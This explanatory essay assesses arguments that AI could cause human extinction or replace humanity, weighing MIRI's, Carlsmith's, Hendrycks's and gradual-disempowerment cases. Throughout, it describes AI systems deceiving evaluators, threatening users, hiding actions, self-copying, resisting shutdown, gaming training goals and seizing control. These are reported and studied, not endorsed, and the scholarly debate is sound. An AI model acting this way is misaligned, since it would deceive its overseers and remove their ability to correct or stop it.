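# Could artificial intelligence replace the human species? The arguments, their strength, and the place of extinction in risk assessments

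## What replacing the human species means, and how it differs from other AI disasters

The replacement of the human species by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which humanity dies out or is displaced, and AI systems run the world instead. Computer scientists, philosophers and, more recently, governments discuss it as the most severe of a range of harms that starts with faulty chatbots and AI-written fraud. They disagree about whether it could happen. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, found that some experts think people could plausibly lose control of AI and that humanity could go extinct as a result. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

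Researchers write about extinction, existential catastrophe, loss of control or disempowerment, which mean different things. "Substitution of the human species", or replacement, is not a standard term in this literature. It adds to extinction the claim that AI takes humanity's place. An asteroid could wipe out humanity without replacing it. Anyone who argues that AI could replace humanity therefore has to show that people could lose their place and that AI systems could then fill it, which would include running the power stations and chip factories they depend on.

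### Extinction, collapse, disempowerment and replacement

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, three outcomes that public debate tends to conflate.

Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* remains. Humans would not be extinct until the last person died, even if the survivors were too few to reproduce. An AI system would cause extinction if it gained control of enough weapons and used them to kill everyone, including people on islands and in bunkers. A catastrophe that killed billions but spared a few thousand would not be extinction, although some forecasting studies count any population below 5,000 as extinct.

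Irreversible collapse leaves people alive but without the capacity to sustain or rebuild a civilization. Suppose that AI systems run the power grids, payments and food distribution of most countries, that all of these fail together, and that the survivors of the resulting wars and famines farm and trade but never regain industry or science. It is hard to establish that such a collapse is irreversible, because one that lasts for centuries may still end in recovery. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a failure to recover by some particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to very different futures if knowledge and the ability to cooperate survived only one of them.

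Permanent disempowerment does not require a disaster. People survive, perhaps in great comfort, but lose for good any real influence over the course of civilization. For example, AI systems might manage a country's firms, draft its laws and advise every judge and minister. The citizens would be healthy and rich, and they would still vote, but their votes would change nothing important, because nobody would understand the systems well enough to redirect them and nothing would work without them. Delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when people have no realistic way to take their decisions back. People routinely delegate decisions to pilots and central banks, but they keep the means to reverse this.

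This is also the vaguest endpoint, because it depends on how much influence counts as real and whose influence matters. Most people who have ever lived had almost no say in civilization's direction, so a critic could fairly ask what such people would lose. Presumably the answer is that some human beings have always directed it, and other human beings could in principle remove them.

Replacement can happen with or without extinction. In one version, birth rates fall in an economy that has no use for human workers, the last people die of old age, and AI systems continue to run factories, do research and explore space. In another, millions of people live on as a protected minority while AI systems run everything else.

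Human extinction and replacement by AI can each happen without the other. If a terrorist group used AI to help make a plague that killed everyone, the power stations would stop and the computers would soon follow, leaving no successor. AI could also replace humans as the species that decides the future without killing anyone, if people lived on comfortably but had no say. Evidence that AI could cause a lesser harm does not show that it could cause a greater one. People live all over the planet, and some depend very little on power grids or ports. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to reach everyone.

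Most AI disasters would be much less severe than replacement. Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use (scams, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons), malfunctions (from unreliable answers to loss of control), and systemic effects such as job losses. After nearly all of these, society could still notice the damage and change course. A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that humanity may survive; several forecasting studies set the threshold at the death of 10% of people within five years. The survivors could still decide their own future, whereas after replacement AI systems would make the decisions and people could no longer put things right.

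Philosophers use the term existential catastrophe for the whole family: extinction, or another permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. Because the family has several members, a probability of existential catastrophe is not a probability of extinction, and the gap between them can be wide. Sienicki and Sienicki write *E* for the event that at least one of their three endpoints occurs, and *C* for a civilization-scale catastrophe to which AI contributes. Then

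P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*)

where *Q* is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once the catastrophe has struck. Some invented numbers make the point. If P(*C*) is 10% and *Q* is 90%, the first term comes to 1%. Add a 3% chance that humanity slides into permanent disempowerment with no catastrophe on the way, and the total is 4%, three quarters of which involves no catastrophe at all. The endpoints can also overlap, so nobody can get the total simply by adding up a separate probability for each.

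### Terminal and final extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2023) counts at least six types of human extinction. Terminal extinction occurs if *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever. Final extinction occurs if it also leaves no successor. In Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, Torres gives genetically modified humanoids and superintelligent AIs as examples of successors. If AI systems take over the world and no human survives, that is terminal extinction without final extinction.

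This has an odd consequence, which Torres illustrates with a stock example. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies. *Homo sapiens* is gone, but final extinction has not happened, because the system still exists and a successor is just whatever comes after. Hardly anyone would find this reassuring, so Torres adds a third type, normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. For those who would accept a successor at all, what it has to be like is a question about values that the biological facts do not settle.

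Torres (2025) observes in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that some writers define humanity to include any successors, even non-biological ones, and that some of them add that the successors must have a moral status comparable to ours. Under such a definition, the last member of *Homo sapiens* could die without humanity going extinct. Someone who wants to preserve our species and someone content to see it superseded could therefore sign the same petition against extinction.

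Torres also makes the stronger claim that many of those who warn most loudly about extinction are largely indifferent to the fate of *Homo sapiens* once a better successor exists. Torres means transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human biology, and longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. This claim is less well supported than the distinction. One of Torres's examples is the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote that reaching humanity's full potential would likely involve transformation into something beyond the humanity of today. But Torres concedes in Truthdig that Ord nowhere says the species should then die out.

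AI could also replace humanity without causing its extinction. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) consider a scenario in which climate change or an incurable virus has already brought humanity close to extinction. They suggest that it might then be useful to envision a successor able to preserve humanity's value and pass it on.

Some cases are borderline. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) asks whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations, software copies of human minds, continued to operate. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns describes cases in which humans survive but humanity arguably does not. In one, a catastrophe leaves a single man and woman who can feed themselves but can never rebuild the population. In another, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, and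 with it language, art and science. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. She argues that if these seem as bad as extinction, "humanity" may refer to what humans can do and achieve, in which case it could in principle continue without humans.

Her cases show that people care about more than the survival of a species. They give less reason to drop the biological definition, because we can use it to say that *Homo sapiens* survived without saying whether its survival was worth much. It is also the easiest definition to check. Under it, the world of the wretched or the witless is not an extinction, though it is an existential catastrophe if it is permanent.

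### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, including science, planning and persuasion. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. Neither term implies consciousness or ill will; a chess program can beat a person without either. Serious trouble may not require superintelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

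Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to pursue goals that its developers, its users or society did not intend. It can arise because developers cannot specify exactly what they want and must train the system on a measurable substitute. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback meant to reward correct answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Misalignment can also arise when a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data.

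Misalignment varies in severity. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", which nobody had intended but did little damage. Misalignment also depends on whose intentions the system is judged against. A system that does exactly what its developer wants may be badly misaligned with everyone else, so aligning AI with its developer's intentions would not automatically align it with society's.

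Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or copying themselves to computers that their developer cannot reach. Someone may have designed or instructed them to do this, or it may be unintended. Researchers have focused mostly on the unintended kind. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions over to AI systems, so it can happen without any system resisting them. They rely on systems whose decisions are too complex, opaque or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking.

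Researchers define loss of control differently. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes both forms. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active form and cover part of the passive form under human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concentrates on unintended active loss of control and cites a three-level scale. "Deviation" does little harm and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does great harm but people can still end it, and "strict" loss of control does great harm and is very hard to end. A warning about loss of control may therefore refer to anything from an agent that ignores an instruction until an engineer switches it off to the end of human rule.

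Passive loss of control leads most naturally to permanent disempowerment, and active loss is the usual starting point for scenarios in which everyone dies. Both need further steps to reach those outcomes, so neither is the same as extinction. Each form can also make the other worse. For example, a government that depends on AI systems for its daily work will find it harder to shut them down if they begin to act against it.

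### From Butler to the 2023 statement

The idea is much older than the technology. "Darwin among the Machines", published by the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, argued that it was only a question of time before machines would have "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, took up Butler's idea in 1951. He reasoned that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 about what is now called misalignment. He said that people who start a machine they cannot effectively interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

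In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how machines could overtake humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good found it curious that so few people made this point outside science fiction.

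Butler and Turing predicted that machines would rule, but in the passages above the machines do not exterminate anyone. Today this would be called disempowerment, or replacement with survivors. Extinction became central to the debate later, especially with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which set out how a machine with the wrong goals might kill everyone.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that called for the world to treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had proposed the single-sentence form. Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to an accompanying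 text, the statement was meant to make it easier to speak up about the most extreme risks, which people still found difficult.

The short statement could attract so many signatures partly because it leaves so much open. It doesn't define extinction, explain how it would happen, or give a probability or date. Torres objected that some notable signatories did not use the word in its ordinary sense, the end of *Homo sapiens*. Whether or not Torres is right, the statement is good evidence that many leading experts took the risk seriously in 2023, but not that they had the same outcome in mind.

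People now take four positions in this debate. Some think a misaligned superintelligence would end humanity if anyone built one. Others fear that, without any sudden attack, competition will push firms and governments to hand over work and decisions to AI until people hardly matter to how the world runs. Successionists think it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, at least under some conditions. Sceptics think the danger is impossible, remote, or a distraction from the harm AI is already doing.

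## The case that a misaligned superintelligence would end humanity

### The second-species argument

The shortest version of this case compares AI to a new species. In *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, the research group AI Impacts sets out three steps: humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities; humans would therefore lose control over the future if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to theirs; and AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. In a 2015 talk, Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees had never flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent machine would do this much better.

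The history of humans and apes shows that a species can come to decide the fate of a physically stronger one without hating it. Human brains are also far from any hard limit on intelligence. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second. Supercomputers can also be far larger than brains, filling a warehouse rather than a skull.

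However, intelligence does not generally bring dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. Human power may also owe more to culture than to individual brains. Carlsmith notes that a lone, uneducated human would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. This matters less for AI systems, which learn from a vast written record of human culture and can use human technology.

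Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference, which is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and what they let them do. Domination also does not always end in extinction. Grace and Young (2024) observe in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones today without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually gained independence. The analogy is a good reason for caution, but it leaves out what a more intelligent species would aim at and why its aims would be fatal to humans.

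### The argument in premises

Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) supplied the theory for this missing part. The most prominent statement of the whole argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in the online publication Lawfare). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who dispute the book's evidence, say that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom. In her review, *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier complains that some of the book's premises "aren't fully explained".

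The premises are easier to find in MIRI's *The Problem*, also from 2025:

1. AI progress will not stop at human-level capabilities.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to exhibit goal-oriented behaviour.
3. It is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because it would be motivated to take actions that wipe out humanity and able to carry them out.

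The conclusion is that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's present understanding. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively. Bostrom made a much weaker claim in 2012, that we cannot "blithely assume" a superintelligence would share human values or leave human interests alone. Showing that disaster is very likely takes much more evidence than showing that safety is not guaranteed.

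MIRI bases its claim that AI will pass human level partly on past cases. In three days, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to being able to beat any human player, without seeing any human games. Engineers can also give an AI system ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of human brains. The Go example shows that human ability is not a natural stopping point, but because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, it doesn't show how fast AI would pass human ability in science or politics.

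MIRI uses "goal-oriented behaviour" to mean only that a system persistently changes the world in ways that produce a particular long-term outcome. The chess program Stockfish changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it, but it never stops playing to win. MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same behaviour, since a system that gave up at each obstacle would never finish a large engineering project. Companies want systems that finish such projects, so they have a commercial reason to make them persistent.

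### Orthogonality

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. A superintelligence could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating the digits of pi. If the thesis is right, a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise or see that killing people is wrong.

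The thesis depends on Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, all of which can serve any end. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. The thesis is therefore compatible with objective moral truths that every fully rational agent would act on, because a machine could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else full rationality requires.

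Carlsmith gives a more mechanical example. If engineers program a system to lose at chess, greater intelligence will make it better at losing rather than lead it to see that it ought to win.

Bostrom grants a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that has too little memory to hold complex goals, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible, not what is likely. Intelligence and decent goals could still go together in most systems that people build, for example because of the material those systems learn from. Orthogonality refutes the claim that a superintelligence would *have to* be benevolent, but the claim that it would probably be malign or indifferent needs separate support.

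### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom's other thesis is that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. An agent can usually do more to achieve its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a future version with a different goal would not pursue the present one. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would also help with almost any goal.

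Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines one that is supposed to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could build more and more instruments to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue if it could get resources without sacrificing anything and had no better use for them. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile if the agent lacks easy ways to acquire and use resources, or if powerful rivals have already taken them.

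The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the third, much stronger claim, that they would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. At least one defense of the argument accepts that it needs the stronger claim. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* says that the case requires "catastrophic instrumental convergence".

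Some researchers have tried to prove a version of convergence mathematically. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, concerns an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, and *V*\* is the most total reward the agent can collect starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and E averages over the rewards the agent might have. Roughly, power is an agent's average ability to get whatever it later turns out to want. Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power as states with fewer, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

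This bears on shutdown because a shut-down agent can go nowhere else. Thorstad gives a small example in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. If shutdown is worth 3, two states in the left room are worth 2 each, and two in the right room are worth 1 each, the agent shuts down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a state in either room, the agent enters that room instead. More swaps lead the agent to stay on than to shut down, because the rooms contain more states that could be given the high value.

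Thorstad replies that counting swaps is weak evidence of how a real agent will behave. There are many ways to harm an old woman crossing the road and only a few ways to help her, but luck is not the reason most people don't rob her. He also imagines engineers replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. By Turner's theorem, most agents would then tend to choose Dreamland. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that Dreamland is just shutdown with more states, then the number of options is not a good guide to its behaviour.

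This is a persuasive criticism of the theorem as a forecast, because developers do not draw an agent's goals at random, but it does not show that they will choose safe ones. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because his other values restrain him, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to lack such values. Convergence alone is therefore not enough to establish the argument's conclusion, and much depends on what goals training produces.

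### Why developers cannot simply specify the goals

A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers in a modern AI system's network so that the system's outputs score better on some measure. Engineers do not write the system's goals into it as instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that such systems are "grown, not crafted". The measure applies to the system's behavior, but two systems with quite different goals could behave identically throughout training. Developers have no reliable way to look inside and check which one they have.

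MIRI divides the difficulty into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal or training measure. Thorstad describes an agent whose developers rewarded it for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the chosen goal into the system. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. In an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

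MIRI compares training with evolution to explain why inner alignment may fail on a grand scale. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but humans came to want sweet and fatty food, which used to be a good sign of nourishment. They kept that preference after they learned to make junk food, when sweetness and fat no longer reliably indicated nourishment. A superintelligence might likewise pursue proxies that matched its training measure only until it became able to change the world.

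In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), a written exchange between Soares and Carlsmith, Carlsmith says that he does not find evolution especially strong evidence for misalignment, because developers can try to avoid it and natural selection could not. Thorstad objects that the textbook examples of misalignment involve very simple systems. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would do this, its reply was a refusal with sensible moral reasons.

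Thorstad's test counts against the idea that a superintelligence would follow instructions too literally, like a genie. It is weaker evidence against MIRI's main worry, since a system can answer ethics questions correctly without those answers guiding everything it does. MIRI explicitly regards "be careful what you wish for" as the lesser danger, because developers do not yet know how to give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing. Thorstad does show that the step from some misalignment to catastrophic misalignment needs an argument.

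MIRI supports this step by pointing to a limit on testing. A system with no chance of taking over may behave well because that is its best strategy, so its good behaviour would not show what it would do with a real opportunity. Developers could find out only by giving it that opportunity, and if they were wrong they would have no second try. Carlsmith doubts there will be a single moment of this kind, because developers will probably deploy systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong, and withdraw them where necessary. Gradual deployment would provide evidence, but it would be less reassuring if a system could tell which mistakes its developers could still correct.

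### Death as a side effect

A superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass at a construction site, which builders destroy without a thought. It describes three ways a superintelligence with goals unrelated to people might kill everyone. The system could take the land, sunlight, water and other resources that people need. It could remove humans as potential rivals, since people who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals. Or it could kill them through industrial growth, if self-replicating machinery gave off enough heat and waste to make the planet uninhabitable.

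A superintelligence might have reasons to spare humans, such as trade or some slight concern for them. MIRI thinks trade would not protect people for long, just as it did not protect working horses once there were cars.

The system would also have to defeat humanity. MIRI asks us to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people. In a week they would do about two hundred years' worth of thinking. MIRI concedes that this would not produce two hundred years of technological progress, because experiments would still take time, but it expects such minds to plan more carefully, run fewer tests and work with very small machines that act quickly.

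Soares suggests that a superintelligence could use machines small enough to spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream. Carlsmith replies that it is harder to describe how a quick takeover would happen without such nanotechnology, engineered organisms or almost unlimited hacking ability. The claim that an AI would want to seize control is therefore separate from the claim that it could, and someone who accepts everything said above about goals could still reject the conclusion.

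### Corporations and states

Corporations and states are also far more capable than any individual, and their goals often diverge from what is good for people. A tobacco company, for example, can profit for decades from a product that kills its customers. Grace and Young list the objection that if competent agents with imperfect goals tend to take over, defenders of the argument need to explain why corporations have not. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* adds that people already manage to coordinate although their goals differ and some are bad.

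Carlsmith answers that human abilities constrain corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human organization. The people in a company need air and food, can refuse orders or talk to the police, and would die in any catastrophe that killed everyone else. Armies have sometimes brought down governments by refusing to shoot. A misaligned AI system that could do its own research, maintenance and fighting would face no such refusals.

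This is a good reply, but it means the case requires more than superior competence and flawed goals. If those were enough to end humanity, some empire would have done it. The AI systems would need a much larger advantage than a state has over its citizens, or they would need to do without human cooperation. As long as they depend on people to run mines and power stations, they are in roughly the same position as a corporation. Still, powerful agents can do enormous harm well before they escape every constraint, as states made up of human beings have done by killing millions of their own citizens.

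### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report in 2021 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the previous ones were true. The premises concern systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do.

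Soares later put his own figures into the same premises.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 85% | Empirical |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | Empirical |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 90% | Empirical, on a conceptual basis |
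| Harmful power-seeking: some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | Empirical |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% | Empirical |
| Catastrophe: this disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | Mainly a value judgement |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% | |

Carlsmith's calculation is

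0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises exactly. The result covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, whereas MIRI's 90% is for extinction alone.

Orthogonality and the general usefulness of power are conceptual claims, which people can assess by argument. They support the premise that alignment is difficult but cannot settle it, because the difficulty depends on training methods and on how well tests expose bad systems. Carlsmith gave this premise a probability below one half, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems and companies to fear liability. He gave a 20% chance that incentives to build systems that plan strategically would be weak, since collections of specialized systems that don't plan this way might do most of the work. Whether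 disempowerment would be a catastrophe depends on value judgments about what makes a future good.

The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. Raising Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 80% each, with his other figures unchanged, increases the total from 5% to about 21%. Lowering both to 10% reduces it to about 0.3%. Treating feasibility and incentives as settled (100%) and leaving his other original figures unchanged gives about 10%. Carlsmith tried low and high values for all his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations seemed salient. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%.

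Much of the disagreement about disempowerment is about warning shots, accidents bad enough to alarm people but not to wipe them out. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back nuclear power, and that societies have held back from human cloning. In his exchange with Soares, he says he can readily imagine research bans and intense international coordination if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares expects few such warnings, because he thinks only a narrow range of ability would let a system do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, as he thinks they did with the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling and was considering raising his figure.

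### Does multiplying many stages bias the answer?

Soares also objects to the method. People like to appear uncertain, so they tend to give each stage of an argument a probability near one half. With *n* stages, the product then comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three stages give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, which Soares finds suspicious. Whatever made the early premises true would probably make the later ones more likely too, and people tend not to raise their later figures enough to allow for this.

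The same method can also make survival look unlikely. Soares supposes that humanity will survive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would conclude that humanity had a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replies that humanity might survive without one of the three. But catastrophe could also happen even if one of his own premises were false, and he accepts that this makes his estimate of the risk a lower bound.

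Carlsmith's main defence is that some claims do have many parts. The prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you should get a tiny probability, and merging its parts into one would hide how unlikely it is. He also reformulated his argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that he avoided the bias, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

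A better check would be for other people to put in their own figures. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah did this without looking at Carlsmith's figures and reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3%, which he later adjusted to about 4%. His agreement doesn't show that the method is sound, because he multiplied the same stages and could have made the same mistake.

Soares's own estimates are the most useful test of how much the extra stages matter. He got 77% with the three-premise version and 69% with all six. The extra stages lowered his answer, as he had predicted, but only by 8 percentage points, while he and Carlsmith are 64 points apart on the same six premises. Most of that gap must come from their different beliefs about the world. They differ most on alignment difficulty and disempowerment, and these two premises alone make Soares's total more than five times as high as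 Carlsmith's.

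## The case that competition and dependence would displace humanity gradually

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Competition could also displace humanity, without an AI revolt or a single dominant superintelligence, by leading firms and governments to rely on AI instead of people.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that evolution may shape AI more than its developers do. Natural selection does not depend on DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated three conditions for it, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet them all:

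- **Variation:** individuals differ. AI systems would differ in their goals, their planning ability and the restrictions their users put on them.
- **Retention, or inheritance:** each generation resembles the one before. Developers adapt older models, reuse training data and imitate successful rivals.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others. Customers buy more of some systems and abandon the rest.

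Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behavior spreads its own kind at the expense of others. The system does not need to intend this, just as a lion that kills a rival's cubs does not need to understand genetics. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy it. Managers will also hesitate to switch off a system their daily operations depend on, so systems that are hard to remove will tend to last.

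Small advantages can add up quickly. Suppose 1% of AI systems cut corners and their numbers grow 10% faster per generation than those of careful systems. They will be the majority after 49 generations, which is less than a year if developers release a new generation every week. But if inspectors shut down 10% of the systems that cut corners in each generation, the advantage disappears, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99.

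Hendrycks also thinks that most of the mechanisms that make animals and people cooperate would not protect humans from AI. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and humans are much more closely related to cows than to AI systems. Moral reasoning would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Hendrycks puts more hope in better training objectives, internal constraints that work like a conscience, and regulation, although he thinks each has weaknesses.

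The three conditions show that AI systems will evolve, but not that they will become selfish. One of Hendrycks's own examples is the web browser. Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because it was faster and more secure, which was good for users. Dog breeders have mostly selected for docility. Which traits spread depends on the environment, and customers, courts and regulators make up much of the environment for AI. The danger is greatest where these groups cannot see what they are selecting, since a system that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is useful.

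*The Selfish Machine*, a critique of Hendrycks, distinguishes this argument from the older claim that AI systems would have a drive toward self-preservation unless built without one. Rebutting one of these arguments does not rebut the other.

### Why economies, states and cultures have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of a gradual loss of power, argues that people could lose control even if AI systems are not selfish and each does what its owner asks. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because institutions depend on them and therefore serve them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

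Most people can buy things because they are paid for useful work. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages no longer go to people by default, and firms have less reason to make what people want. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to faster rivals. Students and employers would also invest less in skills they expected AI to take over, which would make people even less competitive.

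States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need was an important reason states became more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers to carry out orders. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue and machines did most of the policing and fighting, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and a revolution would be much harder.

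Culture has always needed human minds to survive and spread. Ideologies have killed millions of people, but one that killed all its followers would have died out too. AI systems can now write, recommend and discuss ideas, so a harmful idea might eventually spread without a healthy human population. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and it is now easy to get other companies' models to behave like Sydney.

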